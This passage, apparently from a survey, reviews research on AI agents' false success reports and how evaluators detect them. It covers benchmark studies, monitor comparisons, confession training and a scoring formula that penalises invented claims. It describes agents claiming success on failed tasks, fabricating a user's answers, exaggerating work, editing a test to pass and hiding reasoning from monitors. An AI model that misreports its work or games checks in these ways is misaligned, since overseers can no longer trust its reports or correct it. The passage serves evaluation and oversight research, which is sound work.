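Software that sorts the reports can also misread them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and compared the move each model announced with the move it made. The two disagreed in 22% to 33% of cases when a program guessed the announced move from phrases in the model's reasoning, but in at most 1.8% when the model wrote its decision on a separate line. Agents' reports may be easier to sort if each must end with a line such as "done" or "not done".

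### A browser agent that never admitted failure

In 2026, one author used this procedure on a browser agent with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. Each model attempted four tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, the author's software inspected the page itself. For the login task, for instance, the page had to show a "Logout" link. The table gives the number of unadmitted failures:

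| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a given number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

None of the 160 runs ended with an admission of failure. Five of Mistral's deletion runs reached the step limit and ended without a claim. The other 155 runs all ended with a claim of success, and 91 of those claims (59%) were false. A user could not have used the claims to tell the good runs from the bad.

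The agents admitted none of their 91 failures, but those failures come from only six combinations of task and model. Twenty runs of the same model on the same page mostly repeat one observation, so the experiment can't show how often browser agents in general admit failure.

The same author also found a case where an agent did admit failure. Midway through the task, the software cleared the browser's cookies and reloaded the page, which ended the session. Mistral Small noticed that the login page had returned and reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, so the model could admit failure when the page made it obvious.

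In runs with a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the agent missed a subtler failure. It logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. Its final claim was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login," but the login link was there because the agent had logged itself out. This happened in 34 of 89 runs, though the share ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions with the same code and prompt, so a single session could give a very misleading rate.

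Nobody else has repeated this experiment, and the author found several errors in its software. One error put a description of the planned disruption in the agent's prompt, and unadmitted failures disappeared in three conditions. The author at first mistook these conditions for three ways of preventing unadmitted failures. Keeping the success check secret is therefore not enough, and evaluators should also read the prompts the agent received.

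### Failures the agent could not have noticed

An agent can't admit a failure it has no way to notice. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) varied what agents could see while designing mechanical parts. Four models wrote code for 13 parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and attempted each part three times in each condition. Software then measured the finished parts against 122 checks.

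In the first condition, the agent wrote its code in one go and never saw the result. In the second, it could run the code and read the part's measurements, though not the target values or the verdict. The software accepted "DONE" only after the agent had seen measurements of its final version. The third condition split the work between a planner, a coder and a checker, all the same model, with the checker judging from the measurements. The published rates imply these counts:

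| | One go | Must measure first | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Failed | 56 | 35 | 60 |
| Failed, with no claim of completion | 1 | 30 | 56 |
| Correct, with no claim of completion | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Chance of failure after a claim | 36% | 4% | 4% |

When the agent worked in one go, 36% of its attempts failed and 36% of its "DONE" claims were false, so the claim didn't help the user tell successful attempts from failed ones. When the agent had to measure first, 22% of attempts failed but only 4% of claims were false. Adding a checker protected against false claims about as well, but the agents also withheld "DONE" on 11 parts that were correct.

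Many of the failures, about 34 of 56 in the first condition and 53 of 60 in the third, were attempts that never produced a valid solid, which a user would notice anyway. The second condition is more informative about failures that are hard to see. About 26 of its 35 failures were valid solids with the wrong geometry, and the agent withheld its claim on all but 5 of those. Withholding a claim is weaker than admitting failure, though, since an agent that gives up or runs out of steps doesn't necessarily explain what is wrong.

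The agents needed the rule as well as the measurements. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the second condition with the same feedback but without the rule, so the agent could write "DONE" alongside new code it had not yet measured. The share of true claims fell from 96% to 68%. The agents claimed 14 valid but wrong parts as finished, up from 5, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.056). Two of the four models ran this version three months after the original, so changes in the models' software may have contributed.

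Even an agent that has the measurements can report that its work failed and still declare it finished. In one attempt at a bushing, a hollow cylinder, the hole should have run the full 30 mm but stopped at 15 mm. The agent's final reply noted that the hole was half the required length but still ended with "DONE". An evaluator who sorts runs by the last line would call this an unadmitted failure, though a careful user would have found the problem in the text. Evaluators should count runs by the status line but also check the text above it for contradictions.

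The study's results also depend on how strict the success check is. Rodrigues and colleagues found that the first version of their check had passed parts with serious faults, including a plate 8 mm thick with holes only 5 mm deep. Stricter checks changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail, and in 17 of those cases an agent had claimed the failed work was finished. But 13 of the 31 failures claimed as finished in the main results came from a single L-shaped bracket whose description has two reasonable readings. An agent that followed the other reading made a different part from the one the graders wanted, but its report was hardly dishonest. Without the bracket, there are 16 such failures in the first condition, 2 in the second and none in the third, so the comparison between conditions still holds.

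### Admission rates in customer service

Larger samples of failed runs come from benchmarks whose databases record what the agent did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents deal with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and found 1,730 failures. Advani then used word patterns to sort the closing messages of the failed runs, treating phrases such as "successfully" or "has been refunded" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure.

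Of the failures, 616 ended with a claim of success and 753 with an admission or a handover to a person, while 361 were ambiguous. Agents therefore falsely claimed success in 6% of all runs and 36% of failures. The word patterns may count some true messages as false, for example if an agent issued a refund but got another part of the request wrong. Human labels agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of 200 cases, so such errors are probably too rare to change the overall result.

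False claims made up 45% of failures with airline customers and 47% with retail customers, but only 3% with telecom customers. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may stop an agent from declaring success too early. But telecom is the only setting where the customer can do this, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

Comparing models is harder because a stronger model fails on different tasks from a weaker one. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but that share can also depend on how difficult the tasks are. In AppWorld, a second benchmark Advani used, where agents handle email, payments and shopping, it fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. An evaluator comparing how honestly two models report would do better to use tasks that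 both fail.

AppWorld agents report by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the evaluator doesn't have to interpret prose. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The other two still wrote "success" on 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 76%. All of these runs used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate may well be lower now.

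### Misleading reports in real use

Real users rarely write a hidden success check, so studies of everyday work have to judge agents' reports using the session record. One group of researchers did this for 8,600 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and their own work. They counted a message as overselling if it would give a reasonable user too favorable a picture of the work and the agent's own tool outputs or reasoning contained a more accurate one. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

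Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the sessions. Another model drafted the judge's instructions from a short description and annotated examples. The researchers edited these instructions by hand, tried them on 100 random sessions, and revised them after reading the cases marked severe. A case was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge each severe verdict, starting by writing the best case for the agent.

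In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of planning questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking the questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question, saved these as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then wrote that they were confused about where the answers had come from.

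The 1.8% covers only severe cases, so it is far below Yang and colleagues' 37% of reports with any unfaithful claim. It is also a share of all sessions. If one session in 20 contained a serious failure, agents could have oversold their work in about a third of those. The true rate of misleading reports could be higher, because the researchers had difficulty with omissions, which the judge can confirm only by searching the whole session.

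The AI Village gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude agents in the Village promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International declined the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it, and after dozens of emails Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation.

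The agents also exaggerated their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, gave up on tasks and blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks. A simple count of admitted failures would include these reports, but a developer who believed the explanation would look for bugs that don't exist. Tekofsky chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. They do show that a false report can spread when one agent relies on another's summary.

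Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives the share of training runs in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. In a set of environments that earlier models also trained in, the share fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from a classifier that flags only clear-cut cases, so the true shares must be higher. Anthropic divides by all runs rather than failed ones, and a model that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport. The drop could therefore reflect better work, more honest reports, or both.

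OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that avoids this problem. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. Every report should therefore mention the broken tool, and the evaluator only has to count those that don't. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. In a second test, on coding tasks chosen because models are prone to mislead on them, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally adds to its products to discourage such behaviour, so the results compare the models but don't predict what users will see.

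### Reading the agent's reasoning

A person or model monitoring an agent may see only the agent's actions, or may also see its reasoning. Unlike a report, the reasoning isn't meant to inform a reader. It may contain doubts that the agent leaves out of the report, but it may also be long, disorganised or unavailable.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares coding agents' reasoning with their reports in episodes where the agents cheated. Two language models judged whether the agent recognised in its reasoning the conflict in what it was doing, and whether its report disclosed the cheating, misrepresented the code or omitted the cheating. The judges agreed well on both questions (kappas of 0.80 and 0.77). An episode counted as "knew and did not disclose" if the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning and both judges found that the report omitted the cheating or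 misrepresented the code. Some models reported their cheating much more openly than others.

In one episode, a faulty test expected "hello world" to contain three words. The agent, Qwen3.7-Plus, edited the test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why. But it submitted no report, so an auditor could learn why it made the edit only by reading its reasoning. A monitor given only the actions would have seen an agent changing a test to make it pass.

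Reasoning can't always help in this way. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a monitor can rely on it only if the model has to reason in writing to carry out the action and does so in a form the monitor can read. An agent can skip a test, for example, without mentioning it in its reasoning. But *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents described a hidden side task in their reasoning and their tool calls showed no sign of it, monitors detected more of these tasks if they could also read the reasoning.

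*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a large gap between monitors that read only a model's final output and those that read its reasoning or all its messages. The models were small and answered questions that contained a hint, and the monitor had to detect the hint's influence. In several examples, the final answer became shorter and no longer explained its connection to the hint, although the researchers had asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning still contained that connection. The "actions" in this study were answers rather than tool calls. A monitor that can see an agent's test runs and their output has much more evidence, so reasoning may add less.

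OpenAI's December 2025 work on monitorability includes a test that is closer to the problem of false reports. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reused the test on 12 models, explains its design. The model gets a task with some necessary information missing. A monitor reads the model's reasoning but not its final answer, and predicts whether the model will acknowledge the gap or instead mislead the user or claim to have finished. A separate grader labels the final answer. The score measures how well a monitor can predict a false report from the reasoning. It doesn't measure how much the reasoning adds for a monitor that already has the report and the tool outputs. Measuring that would require testing such a monitor with and without the reasoning.

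A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also has to check whether the conclusion follows from it. In Wang's poker experiment, the models nearly always made the move they announced, but that move often didn't follow from their own figures. One model estimated its chance of winning at 0.42, noted that it should raise if the chance was above 0.30, judged that 0.42 was "not significantly above" the limit, and called. Such errors made up 65% of the wrong decisions that Wang could interpret. An agent could note in its reasoning that two tests failed and still conclude that the work is done.

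Reasoning can make a false report more persuasive. Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it had reasoned that the action should have worked and hadn't checked the database. "Great" and "successfully" were among the most typical words in these cases.

### What the closing message does to a monitor

Advani also asked five language models to find false claims of success and varied how much of the agent's text they saw. This compares their performance with and without the closing message. The score is again the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

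| Judge | Whole run | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All five judges were close to guessing, and none did noticeably better with the closing message than without it. Each score rests on only about 200 runs, so the differences are too small to show that the message made the judges worse. The test also made it hard for the message to help, because Advani counted a failed run as a false success only if its closing message claimed success, so the bad runs sounded much like the good ones.

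Tone seems to have affected how the judges rated the remaining failures. They rated admitted failures much worse than unadmitted ones, whereas a judge with access to the true outcomes would have rated the two groups about equally. When Advani rewrote admissions in the style of a confident completion message, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts changed.

The closing messages did contain usable information, however. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Reviewers who checked the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with this classifier and 13% with the best of the five judges. Half of the classifier's alarms were false, and its score fell to about 0.7 or less when Advani trained it on runs with airline customers and tested it on runs with retail customers, or the reverse. It had learned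 how agents phrase false claims in one kind of work rather than how to check whether a claim is true.

GPT-6 Astra's results on Yang and colleagues' coding claims suggest that later judges may do better, but monitoring models' reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

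### Training models to confess

A developer can train the model to write a second report about what went wrong, instead of searching its reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI described such a method, called confessions, in December 2025. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the model first gives its normal answer and then writes a separate confession. During training, the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so a model that took a shortcut can admit it without losing the reward for its answer. The confessions had low false-negative rates, so the models left few cases of misbehaviour unconfessed.

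A confession is closer to a closing report than to private reasoning, because the model writes it after the work and for a reader. But an ordinary closing report also has to present the work, and it may earn the agent a better rating if it sounds successful. A separate confession gives the developer a text whose only purpose is to disclose problems.

*Split Personality Training* also describes a related method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models later admitted to hidden goals in tests designed to elicit them, so the training carried over to a quite different kind of disclosure. This is encouraging for agents' reports because developers can't train on every way a task might fail.

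Both methods change the weights the model uses for its normal work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a separate honest persona in a small add-on to the model. The add-on is switched on only for the review, so training it can't alter how the model does the task. Developers can then make the reviewing persona as cautious as they like, though too much caution gives the reader more false alarms to follow up.

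A reviewer therefore needs a low false-positive rate as well as a low false-negative rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs go wrong and the model confesses to 48 of them. If it also confesses to problems in 19 of the 950 good runs, 72% of its confessions are worth following up. If it confesses to problems in 475 of the good runs, only 9% are, and a reviewer will soon stop reading them. As with the outside summary, the evaluator should also compare the confession with what a capable monitor finds on its own in the trajectory.

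Training a model to be honest won't make it admit a failure it never noticed. The browser agent that took a "Login" link as proof of success saw the evidence but misread it, while the agents that designed parts in one go had no evidence at all. To find out which problem an agent has, an evaluator can check whether the agent saw a sign of the failure in each failed run, such as a failed test or a wrong measurement. The evaluator can then calculate the admission rate separately for runs with and without such a sign. If the agent admits few failures even after seeing a sign, its developer should work on how it reports. If most failures leave no sign in the trajectory, the agent first needs better ways to check its work.

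## Making new claims checkable without rewarding invention

Reviewers often can't verify the claims that are new to them, so a score that counts only new content would give the false "All unit tests pass" as much credit as a true test result. Inventing a result is also easier than obtaining one, because an agent can write "All integration tests pass" without the credentials or time needed to run those tests.

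### What weak reviewers do with different evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied when weaker models can reliably review the work of stronger coding agents. They sort evidence by where it comes from and whether it has been checked. Testimony is anything that comes from the agent, including its summary and the output of tests it ran. Organized but unchecked evidence is material that review software has arranged for the reviewer but not verified, such as a list of work that may be missing. Independently checked evidence comes from something the review software ran itself, such as a test. In the payment example, sentence 5 is testimony, a note that "the retry code may charge a customer twice" is organized but unchecked, and the reviewer's own run of the 41 unit tests is an independent check.

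The study uses 411 real trajectories from three agents, with hidden tests to determine which changes are defective. Only 213 of them can be used to measure whether reviewers catch faulty code, because the other 198 contain a correct change or no change. Another 101 controlled cases include correct solutions and copies from which the researchers deleted one necessary piece. The main set consists of 154 trajectories by GPT-5.4. It includes 101 defective submissions, 76 of which left out required behaviour.

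One omission came from a Django task in which a database filter called `isnull` was supposed to reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a check that the value is in `(True, False)`, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepts 1. The agent had also written a test that uses the integer 1 and would have exposed the mistake, but it could not get the test to run. Saying so in the report would have given the reviewer very useful information that was not in the diff.

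Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted this change when it saw only the request and the diff. It accepted all nine omissions in a 32-trajectory set that the researchers used to design the study. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions from diffs alone. Even with the full trajectory, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17%.

Agents' self-reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions that the researchers had planted. But that figure depends on the agents being candid, and it could fall if developers trained them on a score that rewarded confident new claims.

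Reviewers can use an accurate statement of what is missing. In 15 controlled cases, the researchers deleted part of the logic but left code that still ran. Naming the missing item raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 0.53 to 1.00 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.07 to 1.00. An empty section with the same format did not have this effect, so the content made the difference. However, the researchers knew each item was correct because they had made the deletion themselves.

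Review software that has to guess what is missing does much worse. On 122 held-out trajectories, GPT-4.1 with organized but unchecked evidence caught 69% of the defective submissions but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. These rates imply that about 76% of its rejections were correct. Since 74% of the submissions were defective anyway, a developer learned almost nothing from a rejection. In the Django case, the unchecked notes contained a warning about the list of True and False, and Llama-3.1-8B rightly rejected the change. But with notes of this kind, it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable changes in the main set.

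### An upper bound and a deployable version

| Evidence | Final reviewer | Catch rate | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized but unchecked | GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Official test results | GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Automatic checks, with a reviewer for unresolved cases | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The perfect result in the second row is an upper bound because GPT-4.1 was given the results of the hidden official tests, which also decide which submissions count as defective. A developer with a new change doesn't have hidden tests like these.

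As a reviewer, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of acceptable submissions even with the official results in front of it. Guo and colleagues examined 198 false rejections from further runs with this model and a smaller one from the same family. In 173 of them, the model contradicted the evidence it cited, typically claiming that tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed. They recommend that software act directly on a check's result when it is clear, instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

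The deployable version has to produce its own checks. It first rejects empty submissions, then changes that introduce errors it can find without running the code. Next, a language model writes a test from the request and the diff. The system keeps the test only if the old code fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts the change if the new code passes the test and rejects it if the code fails. Unresolved cases go to Llama-3.1-8B, which may decline to decide.

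On 121 held-out trajectories, this system caught 76% of the defective submissions but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that 68 of its 89 rejections (76%) were correct, again barely above the 74% of submissions that were defective. Only 4 of the 19 submissions it accepted were acceptable. The automatic checks settled only 36 cases, and the final reviewer made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

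Guo and colleagues regard a failing generated test as much stronger evidence than a passing one, because rejections based on a failing test were right 82% of the time and acceptances based on a passing test only 30%. Part of that difference comes from the mix of submissions, since rejecting everything would have been right 74% of the time and accepting everything 26%. They still have good reason to distrust a pass, because in one case the new code passed a generated test that covered only part of the required behaviour but failed the official tests. A score for reports should therefore count a claim as confirmed only when the check covers everything the claim asserts.

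### A score for new and true content

A claim should earn credit only if it is absent from the baseline, relevant to the reviewer's decision and confirmed by a check. Otherwise, an agent can earn credit by restating the diff, reporting true but irrelevant details such as "I read the README first", or making things up.

These conditions still leave a gap, because checks miss some false claims. Suppose an invented claim would earn 1 point if it slipped through, and the checker catches a share $r$ of such claims. If caught claims merely earn nothing, the expected gain from inventing one is $1-r$, which is positive for any imperfect checker. If a caught claim costs $\lambda$ points, the expected gain is

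$$(1-r) - r\lambda,$$

which is negative when $r > 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, invention stops paying once the checker catches more than one false claim in five. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to look for them, so the penalty doesn't require an exceptional checker. The catch is that $r$ may fall during training. Yang and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

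Penalizing only false claims would reward silence, so the score also needs a penalty for omissions. Give each claim or fact a weight $w$ for its importance to the decision. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in N} w_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in F} w_i \;-\; \mu \sum_{j \in O} w_j.$$

$N$ contains the claims that meet all three conditions, with repeated statements of one fact counted once. $F$ contains the false claims, whether or not the diff exposes them. $O$ contains the important facts outside the baseline that the agent left out or got wrong. The evaluator compiles $O$ from the trajectory and the environment, as when measuring coverage. Claims that nobody can check do not affect the score.

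The penalties also determine how sure an agent should be before it asserts something. Suppose that it believes a claim with probability $p$, and that truthfully admitting ignorance would earn and cost nothing. If the claim is true, the agent gains $w$. If it is false, the agent loses $\lambda w$ for the false statement and $\mu w$ for leaving out the truth. Making the claim is worthwhile only if

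$$p > \frac{\lambda+\mu}{1+\lambda+\mu}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and $\mu = 1$, the agent should be at least five-sixths sure of a claim before making it. The reviewer in the 1,000-change example needed the same confidence before accepting a change, because accepting a defective one was five times as bad as inspecting a good one. Without the penalty for falsehood, the threshold drops to one half, so any guess more likely to be true than false scores better on average than saying nothing. An agent that saw two tests fail can't avoid the penalty by claiming not to know the result, because that claim would also be false.

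### Scoring the payment report

For the payment report, the baseline is the request, the diff and the repository, without test results. Suppose the project gives the unit test results a weight of 4, the fact that the integration tests did not run a weight of 3, the gateway's limit a weight of 2 and the missing credentials a weight of 1. The agent's motive for choosing three attempts and the remark about reliability get no weight. The table compares the original report with five variants. One variant replaces sentence 4 with claims that the integration tests and a load test passed, each with a weight of 3, although there was no load test.

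| Report | New content only, unchecked | Full score ($\lambda=4$, $\mu=1$) | Without the penalty for falsehood ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 5 corrected to "Two of the 41 unit tests fail" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentence 5 deleted | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentence 4 alone | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 alone | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Original report | 10 | −14 | 2 |
| Sentence 4 replaced by invented test results | 12 | −46 | −6 |

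The full score ranks the corrected report first and the report with invented results last, whereas a score for new content alone ranks the report with invented results first. The original report gets 6 points for sentences 3 and 4, but loses 16 for the false sentence about the unit tests and 4 for leaving out the real result.

Removing the penalty for falsehood lifts the original from fifth place to joint second. It then ties with the version that omits sentence 5, so including the false assurance doesn't lower the agent's score. It also ranks above the version containing only sentence 4, which is short but entirely true.

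The order depends on the chosen weights. If $\lambda$ were below 3, the original would score higher than sentences 1 and 2 alone. A project's team should decide whether a false all-clear is worse than an empty report before seeing any reports. Otherwise, they could choose the weights that favour their preferred agent.

Adding up points also lets true claims offset a false one. If the agent had included confirmed facts worth another 14 points, the original report would have broken even while still hiding two failing tests. A project team may therefore want to fail any report that is false about something acceptance depends on, whatever its total.

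The evaluator should list the report's length and the effort needed to check it next to the score. The corrected report has 48 words. Dropping sentences 1, 2 and 6 would leave 32 words and the same score of 10, so a reader who can follow the diff would prefer the shorter version. If the evaluator subtracted points for length instead, an agent could make up for an omission by being brief.

The effort needed to check a claim varies even more. A reviewer can confirm the gateway's limit by opening a page and the unit test results by running a command. Testing the client against the real gateway requires credentials, and perhaps permission from whoever owns the account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a test can take one command to run and still be expensive for an organization. The evaluator should record both the computing time and the human work each check takes.

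Evaluators can save some of that work by checking claims of success first. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports on building or improving an agent claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

### Training on part of the score

Experiments with question answering show what happens when a reward leaves out one of these terms. They concern models' answers rather than agents' reports, but the incentives are similar. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Each question came with a list of things a good answer should contain. The usual reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers. They compared it with a reward that also depends on the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct:

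| Reward | List covered | Sentences necessary and correct | Average length | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

When rewarded for coverage alone, the model included more of what it should, but its answers became almost four times as long and a much smaller share of their sentences was worth reading. The second reward kept most of the gain in coverage and avoided the padding. To discourage repetition, Ryu and colleagues divide the credit for each item on the list among all the sentences that address it. They also combine coverage and precision so that a high value of one can't fully make up for a low value of the other. When they used a simple average instead, coverage fell to 26.2%.

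Rewarding accuracy alone can make a model say too little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the main reward only when every claim in a long answer was correct. In one version, Qwen3-4B's accuracy per claim on a biography benchmark rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, but its answers shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2, even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers. The trained Qwen3-4B models also refused to answer about 30% of the benchmark's questions. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, answers grew longer, but accuracy was lower than with any other method they compared.

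The reward also needs a separate term for relevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward in which true but off-topic "filler claims" earned as much as claims that addressed the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%. A heavy extra reward for detail then lowered it to 45.7%.

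No experiment has trained agents on the full score for their reports. The omission term would be the hardest to apply at scale, because someone has to list the important facts for every run.

### Reports that point to their evidence

A report is easier to check if it links each claim to a recorded event or a command the reviewer can rerun. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming to have finished should state which version of the work it checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim and what remains unverified. One agent in their study reported "All clean" after running a code checker and filtering its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." If the agent had included that line beside its claim, a reader could have seen that the check had run but not whether it had found any errors, and a later run did find one.

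In this format, the useful parts of the payment report might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who produced the evidence | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks a fourth call within a minute | Link to the documentation page the agent opened | The gateway's operator | Whether the live gateway enforces the limit |
| The integration tests did not run | Machine log of every command in the run | The software that runs the agent | How the client behaves with the real gateway |
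| Two of the 41 unit tests fail | Command, output and commit identifier | The test program | Why they fail |

The third column is there because an agent can write its own supporting record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the company's claim is false. The paper calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

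Several other proposals build such links into the tools. *RAILS* (2026), a design for paying agents only after verification, labels each piece of evidence as a protected test run, a witness's statement or the agent's own report. In its example, the agent writes "Issue resolved, no breaking changes", but a file in the same bundle shows that it added a software package without approval. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) attaches the record of a coding session to the identifier of the commit it produced, which should make it harder to pass off a test of an old version as a test of the new one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review tool in which every claim links to a place in the code and to the analysis that produced it.

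Showboat, a tool that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, already lets agents write reports that a reviewer can check. The agent uses one command to add commentary and another to run code, and the tool copies the code's output into the document. A reviewer can then rerun every code block and compare the new output with the old, which can reveal an altered result. According to Showboat's documentation, the tool records the output even when a command fails, so a run of the payment project's unit tests would show the two failures. But the agent can delete the latest entry, which the documentation suggests doing after a failed command, and rerunning the document won't reveal the deletion.

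To detect missing results, a reviewer needs a list of the expected checks that was written before the run. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested this idea on simulated sales between AI agents. The researchers committed to a list of 30 runs in advance and had the software sign a record of each. When they withheld one record, their verifier reported that the evidence was incomplete instead of approving the results. Keeping the records added 0.021% to the models' running time.

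Zhu and Chang also found that ordinary transcripts and signed logs could settle none of 12 claims about these experiments, while their own records could settle all 12. They designed the records for those claims, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The signed logs' failure shows that even when a signature proves nobody altered a log, the log may not contain what a reviewer needs.

None of these proposals includes a test of whether linked reports improve reviewers' decisions, and Yang and colleagues say their own suggestions still need one. The closest result is the gain from Luo and colleagues' evidence-linked map, but the reviewer made the links in that map. An agent that chooses its own links may leave out the evidence against it.

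A link can also lead to a real result that doesn't support the claim. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, asked models to judge test records and report what they showed. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but scoring only the verdicts would have missed 16 responses that misreported facts and another 11 that had the facts right but claimed more than the records could support.

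Gao also describes a case in which the test was misleading. Programs often hold back output for a moment, and a "flush" command sends it on immediately. In Django, one part of the code ignored this command. An agent based on a Qwen model changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but did not fix the explicit command. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. It passed, and the agent reported the problem as fixed. A link to that test would have been accurate, and a reviewer who reran the test would have seen it pass. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit command, so that only that command could satisfy the test.
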